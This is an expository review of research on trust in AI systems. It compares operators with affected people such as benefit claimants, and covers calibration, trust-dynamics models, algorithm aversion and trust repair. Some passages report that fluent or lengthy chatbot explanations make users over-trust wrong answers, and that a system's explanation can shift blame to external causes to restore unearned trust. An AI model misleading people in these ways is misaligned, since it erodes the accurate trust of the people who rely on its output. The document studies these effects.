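# Trust in AI systems among operators and affected civilians: how it forms, how to measure it and how to correct it

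## What trust in an AI system means, and whose trust is at issue

Trust in an AI system is the expectation that it will serve one's interests when the outcome is uncertain and one has something to lose. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2024) traces research on the subject to the 1980s. Users of early computerised decision aids tended to follow the advice even when it was clearly wrong, while operators elsewhere ignored sound information from their control systems. Both failures are possible with software that ranks benefit claims, reads scans, proposes military targets, drives cars or answers questions. They concern two groups of people. Operators use a system's output or supervise its action, and can at least formally override it. Affected people, such as benefit claimants, patients, pedestrians and civilians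 in a war zone, bear the consequences of the output but do not operate the system.

From 2013 the Dutch tax authorities used an algorithm to score each application for childcare benefit for the risk of error or fraud. Non-Dutch nationality raised the score. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) reports that a civil servant had to review every flagged file by hand, with no information about why the score was high. The authorities suspended parents' benefits, put them through hostile investigations and for years gave them no answer when they asked what they had done wrong. Tens of thousands of parents and caregivers were falsely accused, and the scandal brought down the Dutch government in January 2021.

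Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is testing an AI model that picks out claims to Universal Credit, a welfare benefit, for review. The department says staff will make all the decisions, but IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports concerns about bias, transparency and stress on claimants. A flag there is also less serious than it was in the Netherlands. In a written answer from October 2026, UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the department stated that it uses no AI or machine-learning model to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. Still, a caseworker may see the flag as a reason to check a claim again, while the claimant reads the letter that follows as an accusation. The two then disagree about what the system is for before either has a view of how well it works.

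### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Most work on operators' trust goes back to Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), which defines trust as the attitude that an agent, either another person or a machine, will help a person achieve her goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Some earlier writers had defined trust as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable, others as the state of being vulnerable. Lee and See organized these definitions with a scheme from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. In this scheme, trust is an attitude, while reliance, which means acting on the system's outputs or actions, is a behaviour that comes in degrees.

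Separating trust from behaviour matters because workload, self-confidence and a person's grasp of the situation also affect what she does. An investigator who infers trust directly from behaviour will mistake the effects of a heavy caseload for effects of trust. In an early experiment, reported in 1994 and summarised by Mehrotra and colleagues, Bauhs and Cooke found that information about an expert system helped users calibrate their confidence in its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

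Trustworthiness is the extent to which a system and the institution behind it deserve trust for a given task. It is a property of the system and the institution, not an attitude or a behaviour.

Any of these can occur without the others. A caseworker may trust a scoring tool and still not use it, because it takes four minutes a file and she has three. Lee and See mention operators like her, who trust the automation and intend to use it but lack the time, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Reliance without trust is at least as common. The philosopher Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) gives the example of a local shop where someone has deliberately poisoned some of the food. Customers with nowhere else to go keep buying there, with suspicion and anxiety. A claimant who needs the money is in much the same position if she thinks the benefits office's software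 is unfair.

People can also trust a system that does not deserve it. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, by contrast, operators rejected automated controllers and undermined the benefits they could have brought. Lee and See use these cases to illustrate two terms from Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 article on automation. *Misuse* is relying on automation inappropriately by unintentionally violating the assumptions under which it works, and *disuse* is rejecting its capabilities.

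Neither term fits every bad outcome. A caseworker who follows a wrong flag may only have been unlucky if flags of that kind are right nineteen times in twenty. An evaluator needs to know how often flags of that kind are right before calling her reliance misuse.

### How well trust fits the system

Lee and See distinguish three ways trust can match or fail to match a system. *Calibration* is how well a person's level of trust matches what the system can do; trust above that level is over-trust. *Resolution* is how finely trust varies with capability, and it is poor when large differences in capability make only a small difference to trust. *Specificity* is whether trust attaches to the right part of the system and the right moment.

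Calibration alone is not enough. Suppose a fraud model flags 100 claims, half from employees and half from self-employed people. Employees' earnings are easy to verify from payroll records, so 45 of the 50 flags on employees are right. Self-employed people's earnings are irregular, and only 25 of the 50 flags on them are right. These shares depend on how common wrong claims are in each group, as well as on the model. A caseworker who has heard that the model is right about 70 percent of the time expects that of every flag, so she trusts the flags on employees too little and the flags on self-employed people too much.

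| Claims | Flags | Right | Share right | Caseworker expects | Her error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 50 | 45 | 90% | 70% | 20 points too low |
| Self-employed | 50 | 25 | 50% | 70% | 20 points too high |
| All | 100 | 70 | 70% | 70% | none |

Her trust is correct on average but wrong by 20 points on every flag. As a result, she may rely on the system too much or too little, depending on the rule she uses to decide which files to open. Suppose she opens a file only when she thinks its flag has less than a 60 percent chance of being right. She opens none, and all 30 wrong flags go through. A colleague who knew the difference between the groups would open the 50 self-employed files and, if he checked them without mistakes, let only five wrong flags through. If the threshold is 80 percent instead, she opens all 100 files, including 50 that contain only five wrong flags.

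Her trust lacks resolution, because it is the same for both kinds of flag even though the system's capability differs by 40 points between them. Someone who expected 70 percent from the employee flags and 30 percent from the others would have the opposite problem, with the difference right but both levels wrong. He needs a better figure for the system as a whole, while she needs to learn which flags are the weak ones.

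Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, extend this point with the example of a classifier that is right half the time, no better than chance. If an explanation reveals that the classifier is more often right on one recognisable kind of case, a user can reasonably trust it on those cases, even though its overall accuracy is unchanged. On their account, trust in a model's correctness requires a pattern that lets the user tell the right answers from the wrong ones, which good average accuracy does not provide.

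Specificity can be functional or temporal. The fraud model might also estimate how much money the office overpaid, and do it badly. A caseworker whose trust has low functional specificity would trust those estimates because she trusts the model's flags. Jacovi and colleagues quote the researcher Robert Hoffman, who trusts his word processor with simple documents but confidently expects it to crash on long ones. His trust has high functional specificity, as does most people's trust in software they have used for years. Temporal specificity concerns changes in what the system can do. After a reform of the benefit rules, a model that learned from old claims may be worse for some months, and trust with high temporal specificity would fall for those months and then recover.

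"Calibrated trust" remains the usual name for the goal. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (Haritz, Krone and Liebig, 2026), for example, proposes making it an explicit aim of teaching. But Mehrotra and colleagues found no agreed definition of appropriate trust in the literature. Part of the confusion is a long-standing failure to separate attitude from behaviour. One early study defined trust calibration as the relation between users' reliance and the system's reliability, which leaves out attitude.

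### Can anyone trust a machine?

Many philosophers would object to the vocabulary used so far because they distinguish trust from reliance. Baier held that trusting people means relying on their good will towards you, not merely on their habits, fear or greed. Kant's neighbours told the time by his regular habits. If he had slept in one morning, he might have disappointed them, but he would not have let them down or betrayed them. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) adds the example of a burglar who relies on a woman keeping to her usual routine next Monday, though it would be odd to say that he trusts her.

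If trust requires good will, or at least the possibility of betrayal, then it does not seem to apply to machines. *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance* (2025) argues that a robot can disappoint people by malfunctioning or by being less capable than they thought, but cannot betray them, because betrayal requires self-interest and an intention to harm. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) reports the view that trust in artefacts is a category mistake, and raises the concern that talk of "trustworthy AI" encourages people to see software as human-like. People who build AI systems also dispute this question. In *Honesty and Its Limits*, Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026) argue that trusting something is one way of treating it as a person, to whom gratitude and resentment are fitting responses. They conclude that a developer whose safety case presents a system as a mere tool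 should argue from the system's reliability, as one would with a calculator, not its honesty.

One weakness in the argument is the betrayal test, which is cruder than what Baier wrote. She said that people who trust can be "betrayed, or at least let down", and *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* criticizes most of the later literature for dropping the second half of that phrase. For public institutions, being let down matters more than being betrayed. An office that buys a fraud-detection model and never tests it lets claimants down badly, even if nobody there wished them harm.

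The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* collects objections to defining trust as reliance on someone's good will. People seem to trust strangers without presuming good will, and a confidence trickster relies on his victim's good will without trusting her. Katherine Hawley's alternative does not require any particular motive. In her account, to trust someone to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it and to rely on them to meet that commitment.

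Jacovi and colleagues apply this idea to machines, proposing that trust in an AI model is always trust that it will keep to some contract, explicit or implicit. A person trusts a model to keep to a contract if she believes it can and accepts vulnerability to what it does. The contract might cover accuracy on a certain kind of case, privacy, or equal treatment of different groups. Jacovi and colleagues want developers to state which contracts their models keep.

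This only partly answers Baier. Jacovi and colleagues accept that "reliance" is the right word where nobody attributes intent, and they use "trust" for AI because people do attribute intent to it. That does not make the attribution correct. They also write that AI has no real intent and that the word "contract" implies an obligation on the developer, so the obligation falls on humans. Simion and Kelp, whose 2023 account Nejati-Mehr and colleagues discuss, go further and argue that an artefact's functions give it norms which it is itself "obligated" to follow. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues are not convinced that a tool can have commitments, and it is hard to see what a fraud model would owe a claimant beyond what its owners owe her.

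This disagreement matters little to someone who has to find out whether trust is misplaced. A reader who sides with Baier can split every statement about trusting the fraud model into an expectation about how the model performs and trust in the people who built, bought and run it. Lee and See's definition allows the word "trust" for both. The split is useful whichever side the reader takes, because the two parts call for different evidence. Test results are evidence about the model's performance, while what the office did the last time its software failed is evidence about the people.

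The contract idea is more useful for showing that the caseworker and the claimant may be trusting the same model with different things. The caseworker expects that flagged claims will often turn out to be wrong. The claimant expects the office not to single her out for her nationality, and she expects someone who knows why the model flagged her to look at her file. A model could fully meet the caseworker's expectation while violating all of the claimant's, and a single accuracy figure would not reveal this.

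### Trust that trustworthiness causes

Trust can be at the right level for a bad reason. Jacovi and colleagues therefore call trust *warranted* only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. They give the example of a user who trusts a model because its interface is polished. She will often be right, because well-funded projects tend to produce both good interfaces and good models. But the interface doesn't make the predictions good, and if the model got worse while the interface stayed the same, her trust would not change. They cite a study of a clinical tool in which the interface could raise doctors' confidence without significantly raising their accuracy.

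The definition suggests measuring people's trust, changing the real quality of the system (by handicapping it, improving it, or replacing it with one that is always right), and then measuring trust again. How much trust changes indicates how far it was warranted.

Trust can be calibrated without being warranted. Suppose the caseworker in the earlier example got her 70 percent from the look of the software rather than from any record of results. Her trust is calibrated on average, but only by luck. If an update lowers the true share to 50 percent without changing the interface, she stays at 70. Mehrotra and colleagues likewise expect warranted trust to be appropriate for the most part, but note that appropriate trust need not be warranted. Trust can also pass the causal test and still be at the wrong level, since it may respond to a system's quality but far too little.

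Philosophers draw a related distinction between *well-grounded* trust, which is placed in something trustworthy, and *justified* trust, which is based on good evidence. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) stresses that the two are independent. For example, a caseworker who trusts this year's model because she read an honest audit of last year's has justified trust, even if an engineer has since broken the model. Her trust is misplaced because her information is out of date, and a course on thinking critically about algorithms would not fix that.

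This account fits operators better than claimants. The causal test assumes that people who trust a system have some way to learn how good it is. Operators can learn this, however imperfectly, from the cases they see. Claimants usually have to depend on auditors, courts or journalists. Jacovi and colleagues accept expert opinion as a source of warranted trust for non-experts, but note that whether the expert deserves trust is then a question about people. They also hold that trust in a model that comes from trust in its developer is trust between people by proxy, and that their definition of warrant does not cover it. This leaves a gap for affected people, whose trust is mostly in the institution.

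### What separates operators from affected people

European law already distinguishes operators from affected civilians. The definition of AI literacy in the EU's AI Act, which Haritz and colleagues quote, lists "providers, deployers and affected persons", each with their own rights and obligations. Jacovi and colleagues illustrate the difference with a credit-scoring model. The loan officer risks lending to an applicant who later defaults, while the applicant risks being refused or charged a higher interest rate than she deserves. Jacovi and colleagues speak of the applicant's trust in the model only if she has a choice about using it.

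Operators generally know more about a system than the people it affects, though sometimes not much more. The Dutch civil servant saw a score and no reasons, and the parents did not learn for years what they were supposed to have done. Many affected people will not know that a system exists, so they neither trust nor distrust it. Distrust, as Jacovi and colleagues define it, includes a belief that the system may not act in one's interest, while the absence of trust includes no belief. A survey that counts both as "low trust" mixes people who have judged the system with people who have never heard of it.

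Operators and affected civilians differ more sharply in the feedback they get. A caseworker handles many flags and can learn from the ones she investigates which kinds tend to be wrong, although she never sees the incorrect claims that the model failed to flag. A claimant sees only her own case. Even if she is certain that the flag was a mistake, she cannot tell from it whether the model errs once in a hundred times or every other time. She therefore mostly cannot develop the resolution and specificity that operators can acquire with practice.

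Operators and affected people also differ in how much choice they have. An operator's trust matters because it affects what she does with the output. A claimant can appeal, complain, or stop claiming and go without the money, but she cannot refuse to be scored. Continuing to claim is no more evidence of trust than shopping at the store with poisoned food in Baier's example. Other affected people may have more choice than the claimant, or less. A patient can often ask for a second opinion. A pedestrian can hardly avoid every driverless car in town, and a civilian near a target proposed by software may have no warning. People who use a chatbot for medical or legal advice belong to both groups, since they decide whether to follow the answer and also bear the result.

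An error mostly harms the affected person. A caseworker who passes on a wrong flag may lose an hour or have to answer a complaint. The Dutch families, by Amnesty International's account, fell into debt, and some lost their homes. The tax authorities had to prove that the system was efficient, which gave them an incentive to recover as much money as possible whether or not the accusations were true. Jacovi and colleagues hold that trust requires risk to the person trusting. By that standard, an operator with nothing to lose is relying on the system at someone else's risk rather than trusting it.

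## How operators come to trust a system, and how errors change that trust

A caseworker already has some trust or distrust in a fraud model before she sees its first flag, because of her manager's description, a colleague's complaint and her own views about computers. *Trust in automation: Integrating empirical evidence on factors that influence trust* (Hoff and Bashir, 2015) reviews 101 papers containing 127 studies and sorts the influences on trust into three layers. *Dispositional trust* is a person's lasting tendency to trust automation in general. *Situational trust* depends on the circumstances of use and the operator's state at the time, such as how busy she is or how sure she is of her own judgment. *Learned trust* comes from what she has heard about the particular system and, later, from using it.

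An office can give staff better information or more time per file, but it can do little about their dispositions. Zhang et al., who used the three-layer model to study trust in automated vehicles, list culture, age and gender among the things that shape disposition.

*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) gives some idea of how much a person's disposition to trust machines matters. In its experiment, 75 participants looked at 150 pictures and then chose the picture they had seen before from each of 40 pairs. For each pair, they answered alone, received a recommendation from an automated aid, gave a final answer and learned whether it was correct. They then rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70, 80 or 90 percent of the time, depending on the group. Trust after the last pair was about 1.3 points higher for each extra percentage point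 of reliability, and about 0.45 points higher for each extra point on a questionnaire about trusting machines that participants had completed beforehand.

Disposition had no significant effect on how far trust moved after a single right or wrong recommendation. It may mostly set people's starting level of trust. The experiment took about half an hour, though, and a difference in starting level could fade over months of use.

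### Reasoning, analogy and feeling

Hoff and Bashir's layers describe where trust comes from, while Lee and See distinguish three routes by which people turn information into trust. On the *analytic* route, the caseworker reasons from evidence. She reads the test results, estimates how often flags are wrong and considers the consequences of a wrong flag. Lee and See think this reasoning is a useful guide to how much trust someone ought to have, but they doubt that trust usually develops this way, because expert decision makers seldom calculate consciously or compare every option.

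The *analogical* route takes less effort. The caseworker decides how much to trust the system from its reputation or from the familiar category it seems to belong to. Reputation can affect behaviour even when it is false. People respond more slowly to warnings after false alarms, and Lee and See describe a 1995 experiment in which Bliss, Dunn and Fuller counteracted this with gossip that false alarms were rarer than they were. Trust based on a category can also collapse in abnormal conditions, because the assurances that came with the category no longer hold.

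Lee and See call the third route *affective* because people feel trust as well as think about it. They argue that feeling influences reasoning more than the reverse. Part of their evidence comes from a gambling task. Before healthy participants could say which choices were risky, they had begun to avoid them and to sweat slightly when considering them. Patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex did not sweat in this way and played much worse. This supports a role for emotion in decisions under risk, but the participants had no automated advice to trust or distrust.

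An operator's trust can also rest on knowing how well a system has performed, how it works, or what its designers meant it to do. Lee and See call these *performance*, *process* and *purpose*. Trust tends to be more stable when it rests on several of them than when it rests on one. If the caseworker knows only that the model has been right nine times out of ten, a bad week removes her only reason to trust it. If she also knows that it compares declared earnings with payroll records, she can see why it did badly in a week when an employer filed its records late.

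Explaining a system's purpose can reduce trust if the explanation does not match what people see. Lee and See report that trust between people suffers particularly when a manager's actions contradict her stated intentions. An office should expect a similar loss of trust if it introduces a model as a way to help claimants correct honest mistakes and then judges staff by how much money they recover.

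### First use and the first visible error

The classic experiments on trust during use took place in a simulated pasteurization plant. In John Lee and Neville Moray's 1992 study, which Yang and colleagues summarise, participants controlled two pumps and a heater, and could run each by hand or leave it on automatic. They completed 60 trials over three days, including ten for training, and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each trial. A pump failed to respond accurately on trials 26 and 40. Trust rose slowly while the pump worked and dropped sharply after each fault.

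Lee and Moray modelled changes in trust with a time-series equation, in which trust after a trial depends on trust after the previous trial, how much the plant produced and whether a fault occurred. Because earlier trust carries over, a fault can also affect trust on later trials. Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, found that the effects of faults spread over several trials.

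In Lee's thesis, operators' trust and their confidence in their own manual control, together with a term for each person's standing bias, accounted for between 60.9 and 86.5 percent of the variation in use of the three automatic controllers. The bias term accounts for some of that, so trust and self-confidence explain less on their own. Later work by Lee and Moray gives the simple rule that people use automation when they trust it more than they trust themselves. So after the same bad flag, an experienced caseworker may go back to choosing files herself while a new recruit continues to follow the model, even if both lose the same amount of trust.

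Lee also found that operators monitored automation more often when they did not trust it. They therefore see more of what a distrusted controller does, including its recovery from errors, than of what a trusted one does. A later section explains how this can lead to over-reliance.

The picture experiment by Yang and colleagues shows in more detail what makes an error damaging to trust. Participants answered before they received the aid's recommendation, so the experimenters could separate the aid's mistakes from the participants' own.

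| Participant's first answer | Aid's recommendation | Final answer | Average change in trust (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

With everything else equal, a wrong recommendation reduced trust nearly three times as much as a right one increased it. Among participants who started with the right answer, trust fell by 5.0 points if they followed the bad advice but by only 3.7 if they ignored it, although the aid was equally wrong in both cases. Yang and colleagues call this *outcome bias* and find it worrying because the outcome depends on the human as well as the machine. A caseworker may lose less trust in a model after a wrong flag she catches in time than after one she misses, although both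 are equally good evidence about the model.

Participants also gained more trust when the aid was right about a pair they had got wrong. They lost more trust when it failed on a pair they had got right than on one they had got wrong (5.0 points against 4.2), but the difference was only marginally significant. This weakly supports the common idea that failing on a task that looks easy damages trust more than failing on a hard one.

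### A model of how trust moves

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, propose a simple formula for these movements. An operator's trust is

trust = a / (a + b),

where *a* stands for the favourable evidence she has accumulated and *b* for the unfavourable evidence. The starting values represent her attitude before first use. Each success adds a fixed amount *ws* to *a*, and each failure adds a fixed amount *wf* to *b*. Mathematically, the formula gives the mean of a beta distribution, a standard way to represent uncertainty about a quantity between 0 and 1.

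Suppose the caseworker starts with a = b = 2, so her trust is 0.5. The weights, which are invented, are ws = 1 for a success and wf = 3 for a failure, so a failure counts three times as much as a success.

| Stage | a | b | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before first use | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| After nine right flags | 11 | 2 | 0.85 |
| After one wrong flag | 11 | 5 | 0.69 |
| After 17 more right flags | 28 | 5 | 0.85 |

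After nine right flags, one wrong flag erases almost half the trust the operator has gained, and it takes 17 more right flags to regain it. But each error lowers her trust less as she sees more flags. If the first flag had been wrong, her trust would have fallen from 0.50 to 0.29. After 100 flags, 90 of them right, her trust is about 0.74, and another wrong flag lowers it by less than 0.02.

If the system's reliability *r* stays constant, trust eventually settles at

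r × ws / (r × ws + (1 − r) × wf).

At 90 percent reliability this gives 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75. If her trust is an estimate of how often the model is right, that estimate stays 15 points too low however long she uses the model. Experience alone would bring her to the right figure only if she gave successes and failures equal weight. But she may have good reason to give failures more weight. If a wrong flag stops a family's benefit for a month and a right one saves the office a small sum, a trust rating that reflects the stakes should be below 0.9.

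Under this formula, an operator's trust can fall sharply after a failure even if she weighs successes and failures equally. Suppose ws = wf = 1 and she has reached a = 11 and b = 2. Another success would raise her trust by about one point, and a failure would lower it by six. Someone who expects a system to work learns more from a failure than from a success, so a sharp fall in trust does not by itself show that she is being unfair to the system. The weights that Guo and Yang estimated from data are better evidence of unfairness, and for most people the weight on failures was larger.

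Those data came from 39 people who each completed 100 trials, flying four simulated drones while checking the drones' threat warnings, which were right 70, 80 or 90 percent of the time. The model's predictions differed from reported trust by about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.10 for a version of Lee and Moray's equation. The model relied on participants' own trust ratings from the first ten trials and every tenth trial afterwards. With ratings only every 25 trials, the error rose to 0.085.

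Guo and Yang class most participants as "Bayesian decision makers", whose trust followed the system's performance and then stabilized. The trust of "oscillators" swung up and down throughout. Four "disbelievers" reported very low trust almost from start to finish. An office's average trust score could hide a few staff whose trust will stay low however well the system performs.

The model treats every failure alike, regardless of how easy the task looked, how much harm followed or what caused the error. It also ignores the order of results, so one failure followed by nine successes gives the same trust level, 0.69, as nine successes followed by one failure. In practice, a caseworker whose trust falls to 0.29 on the first day may stop opening the flags and never see the nine correct ones. Guo and Yang acknowledge that they assume the system's ability is constant and its results are known immediately.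 But an investigation into a benefit claim can take weeks, and a software update can change the AI system's reliability overnight. The formula predicts that an operator who has already handled hundreds of cases would adjust only slowly to that change.

Trust also depends on whether a system repeats one kind of fault or shows several. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026), 54 people assembled six tangram puzzles with a robot arm that failed on the second, fourth and sixth. For some participants the arm had the same fault each time, either freezing for 15 seconds, putting a piece in the wrong place or failing to grip one. For others all three faults occurred. Repeated faults of one kind reduced trust and perceived intelligence less than a mixture did. People can learn to expect a familiar fault and work around it, whereas a mixture leads them to think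 that anything might go wrong. The caseworker who knows that flags on self-employed people are weak can likewise expect those errors and work around them.

Finally, the formula assumes that operators notice successes and failures correctly. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback*, asked people to review a simulated system that located objects in photographs. Its accuracy never changed, but participants thought it was getting worse. Those who had to correct the boxes it drew around objects judged it less accurate, and trusted it less, than those who only marked its answers right or wrong. When the system instead picked out the words that revealed a text's topic, which is partly a matter of opinion, correcting it did not lower trust or perceived accuracy, and participants thought it was improving even though its accuracy was again constant.

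### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

People may lose more trust in an algorithm than in a person after the same error. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which participants watched an algorithm make forecasts, watched a human forecaster, watched both or watched neither. Participants then chose whose future forecasts would determine their reward. Those who had watched the algorithm were less confident in it and less likely to choose it, even when they had just seen it outperform the human. Dietvorst and colleagues attribute this to people losing confidence faster in an algorithm than in a human who makes the same mistake. In Guo and Yang's model, this would mean that *wf*, the weight given to a failure, is larger for machines than for people.

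*Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) seems to contradict this. Across six experiments, lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. The tasks included making a numerical estimate about an image and forecasting song popularity and romantic attraction.

The two sets of results conflict less than their titles suggest. Dietvorst and colleagues found the strongest aversion among people who had seen the algorithm err, whereas Logg and colleagues mostly studied people who had only its advice and a label naming the source. People who haven't seen a machine err may expect it to be good at numbers, and so be more disappointed when it makes a mistake.

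Algorithm appreciation was weaker when participants chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own than when they chose between the algorithm's and another person's. It was also weaker among experienced professionals with expertise in forecasting, who relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did and were less accurate as a result.

Boston University's *Algorithm Appreciation* reports a different proposal, by Castel and colleagues, that people accept algorithms more readily when deciding for others than for themselves. This could be part of the answer, but the experiment with participants' own estimates does not test it. That experiment varied whose judgment competed with the algorithm, and people can prefer their own judgment whether the result affects them or someone else.

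Most operators resemble the people Dietvorst and colleagues found to be averse to algorithms. A caseworker, for example, sees the system flag files wrongly, has her own opinion of each file and considers herself an expert. Results from lay people using an algorithm for the first time are a poor guide to her trust in the system, though they may be a good guide to the trust of someone who asks a chatbot about a rash.

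Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2020) found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. This seems at odds with the finding of Honeycutt and colleagues that correcting a system lowers trust in it. But Dietvorst and colleagues looked at whether people used the algorithm, which is reliance, while Honeycutt and colleagues measured trust and perceived accuracy. The tasks also differed, since adjusting a forecast gives people a say in an uncertain result, while redrawing a misplaced box makes them look closely at an obvious mistake. Staff who are asked to correct a model's errors may therefore come to think less of it, even as their corrections improve it.

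### Language models and the look of a good answer

An operator can judge a fraud flag by little except whether it turns out to be right, but readers can also judge a language model's answer by its style, and they can do so at once. In Lee and See's terms, this invites trust by analogy. Someone who reads a clear, well-organized paragraph about drug interactions may put it in the same category as a pharmacist's advice. Lee and See warned in 2004 that people might infer the wrong category from the way a computer communicates and expect too much of it. They also cite work by Nass and Lee in which software that used phrases such as "You should definitely do this" tended to appeal to dominant users, while software that used "Perhaps you should do this" tended to appeal to submissive ones. How certain the wording sounded affected whether users accepted the advice, for reasons unrelated to its quality.

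Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, used multiple-choice and short-answer questions to compare people's confidence in a model's answers with the confidence implied by the probabilities the model assigned to them. People who saw the model's ordinary explanations overestimated how often it was right, which is a failure of calibration. Their confidence also distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than the model's probabilities did, which is a failure of resolution. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the experimenters reworded the explanations so that their tone matched the model's internal confidence, both calibration and resolution improved.

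Newer models make different mistakes, so the size of the overestimate may have changed since. The effect of length comes from how people read, so it seems less likely to disappear. The remedy of matching a model's wording to its internal confidence helps only if that confidence predicts accuracy well.

Fluency also interferes with learning from experience, because an operator can count only the errors she notices. Suppose a chatbot is right 80 percent of the time. With the invented weights from before, her trust settles at 0.57 if she notices every error. If polished prose leads her to miss half of them, the chatbot seems right 90 percent of the time and her trust settles at 0.75. If she misses three quarters, her trust reaches 0.86, which is higher than the chatbot's true reliability. This is one way people can come to over-trust a chatbot after long use, even though they weigh failures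 heavily.

Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, tried to detect such over-trust during conversations. Their chatbot handled hiring, financial and legal tasks in 15 sessions with 144 recorded steps. Software estimated the user's trust from ratings and whether the user accepted the outputs, then compared it with an estimate of how far the system deserved trust. The design called for an explanation when the user's estimated trust was too high, but in all six cases observed in the logs, correction narrowed the gap. Six cases are very few, and the estimate of trustworthiness depended on an observer's judgment of each step. A correction can also close the gap by improving the answer, without making the user more cautious.

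### What repairs trust after a failure

After an error lowers trust, a system can be made to respond in ways that raise it again. Most research on recovery studies these responses, which Pak and Rovira (2023) call *trust repair* in *A theoretical model to explain mixed effects of trust repair strategies*. The usual responses are apologies, explanations, promises and denials. In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025), for example, a robot that has gone to the wrong room may explain briefly that it mixed up the room numbers. In a longer explanation, it blames a smudge on its cameras and adds that a staff member has cleaned the lens, "so this won't happen again". The quoted phrase is also a promise, so it is hard to tell whether any gain in trust comes from the explanation or the promise.

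Studies of trust repair have produced conflicting results. Pak and Rovira cite a 2022 review by Esterwood and Robert that found no consistent effects in research on robots. Many experiments measured trust only after the repair and compared one strategy with another, so they cannot show how much of the lost trust came back. Studies that did check often found that trust did not fully recover. For example, *When Robots Say No* (2025) reports that repair strategies did not return trust to its level before the failure.

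Pak and Rovira explain trust repair as a form of persuasion. A message with real information about the error can change someone's mind if she has the time and motivation to think it through. A bare apology works, if at all, because she takes it at face value. Pak and Rovira expect trust regained through careful thought to last longer, and they predict that repetition will make explanations more effective and apologies less so. They also expect a distracted operator to get little from an explanation, and a caseworker with three minutes per file may never read one.

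*WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) provides evidence against the prediction about repetition. It reports that explanations, like apologies and promises, become less effective at restoring trust as failures accumulate. This would make sense if operators take an explanation to mean that the cause is known and someone is dealing with it, because after the fourth failure they have reason to doubt that.

Promising to do better after an error carries the clearest risk. Tabatabaei and colleagues describe two experiments on such promises. In one, by Karli and colleagues, a promise raised trust more than an explanation did. In the other, by Nesset and colleagues, a robot made a promise and then failed again, and trust fell further than if the robot had not responded to the first error. The findings are compatible because the second experiment tested a broken promise. A developer who does not know what caused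 an error should not let the system promise that it will not happen again.

How well an explanation restores trust also depends on where it puts the blame. In a navigation task by Bai and Chen, which *When Robots Say No* summarises, trust recovered best when the explanation pointed to external factors and worst when it pointed to a lack of integrity. Pointing to external factors helps people judge the system correctly if those factors really were the cause, but otherwise it restores trust that the system has not earned. Most of these experiments count higher trust as success, but higher trust can do harm. If the fraud model has wrongly flagged a self-employed claimant, for example, the caseworker ought to trust its flags on self-employed people less. It would be better to tell her which flags the error affects than to restore her trust in all of them.

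Acknowledging a failure seems to help more reliably than any particular wording. In the tangram experiment, people rated the robot higher when it acknowledged its faults than when it carried on without comment, especially after it had misplaced or failed to grip a piece. Even a vague message that something might have gone wrong helped. When the robot named the exact fault after either of those two errors, it also corrected it, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of an accurate diagnosis from the effect of the repair. Other work that Tabatabaei and colleagues cite suggests that the repair itself matters. Lane and colleagues found that robots restored more trust by correcting mistakes at once than by waiting for permission, and in an online study by Lee and colleagues, even an imperfect attempt at repair was better than none.

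Chatbots often apologise for mistakes, but there is less evidence about whether this helps. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) compared rote, empathic and explanatory apologies after a chatbot's mistake and found that users broadly preferred explanations. Users disagreed about which kind of apology was appropriate for hallucinations, in which a model states something false as fact. The experiment measured preferences and had no condition without an apology, so it does not show that any of the apologies restored trust. It also ended after a single scripted reply, whereas in ordinary use the chatbot's next message contains a new answer and the user has to decide whether to believe it.

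## How to establish how far the system deserves trust

The caseworker who expected 70 percent of flags to be right trusted some flags too much and others too little. We can tell this only because the example gave the true shares of correct flags, which somebody in a real office would have to measure. Trust can be judged too high or too low only against a measured level of performance, called a reference, and whoever sets the reference makes choices that change the judgment.

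### Fixing the reference

The reference has to come from the task people will use the output for. Finding claims that contain an error is a different task from finding claimants who lied. If an office counts every corrected claim as a success, it will credit its model with catching fraud when the model has mostly caught misread forms.

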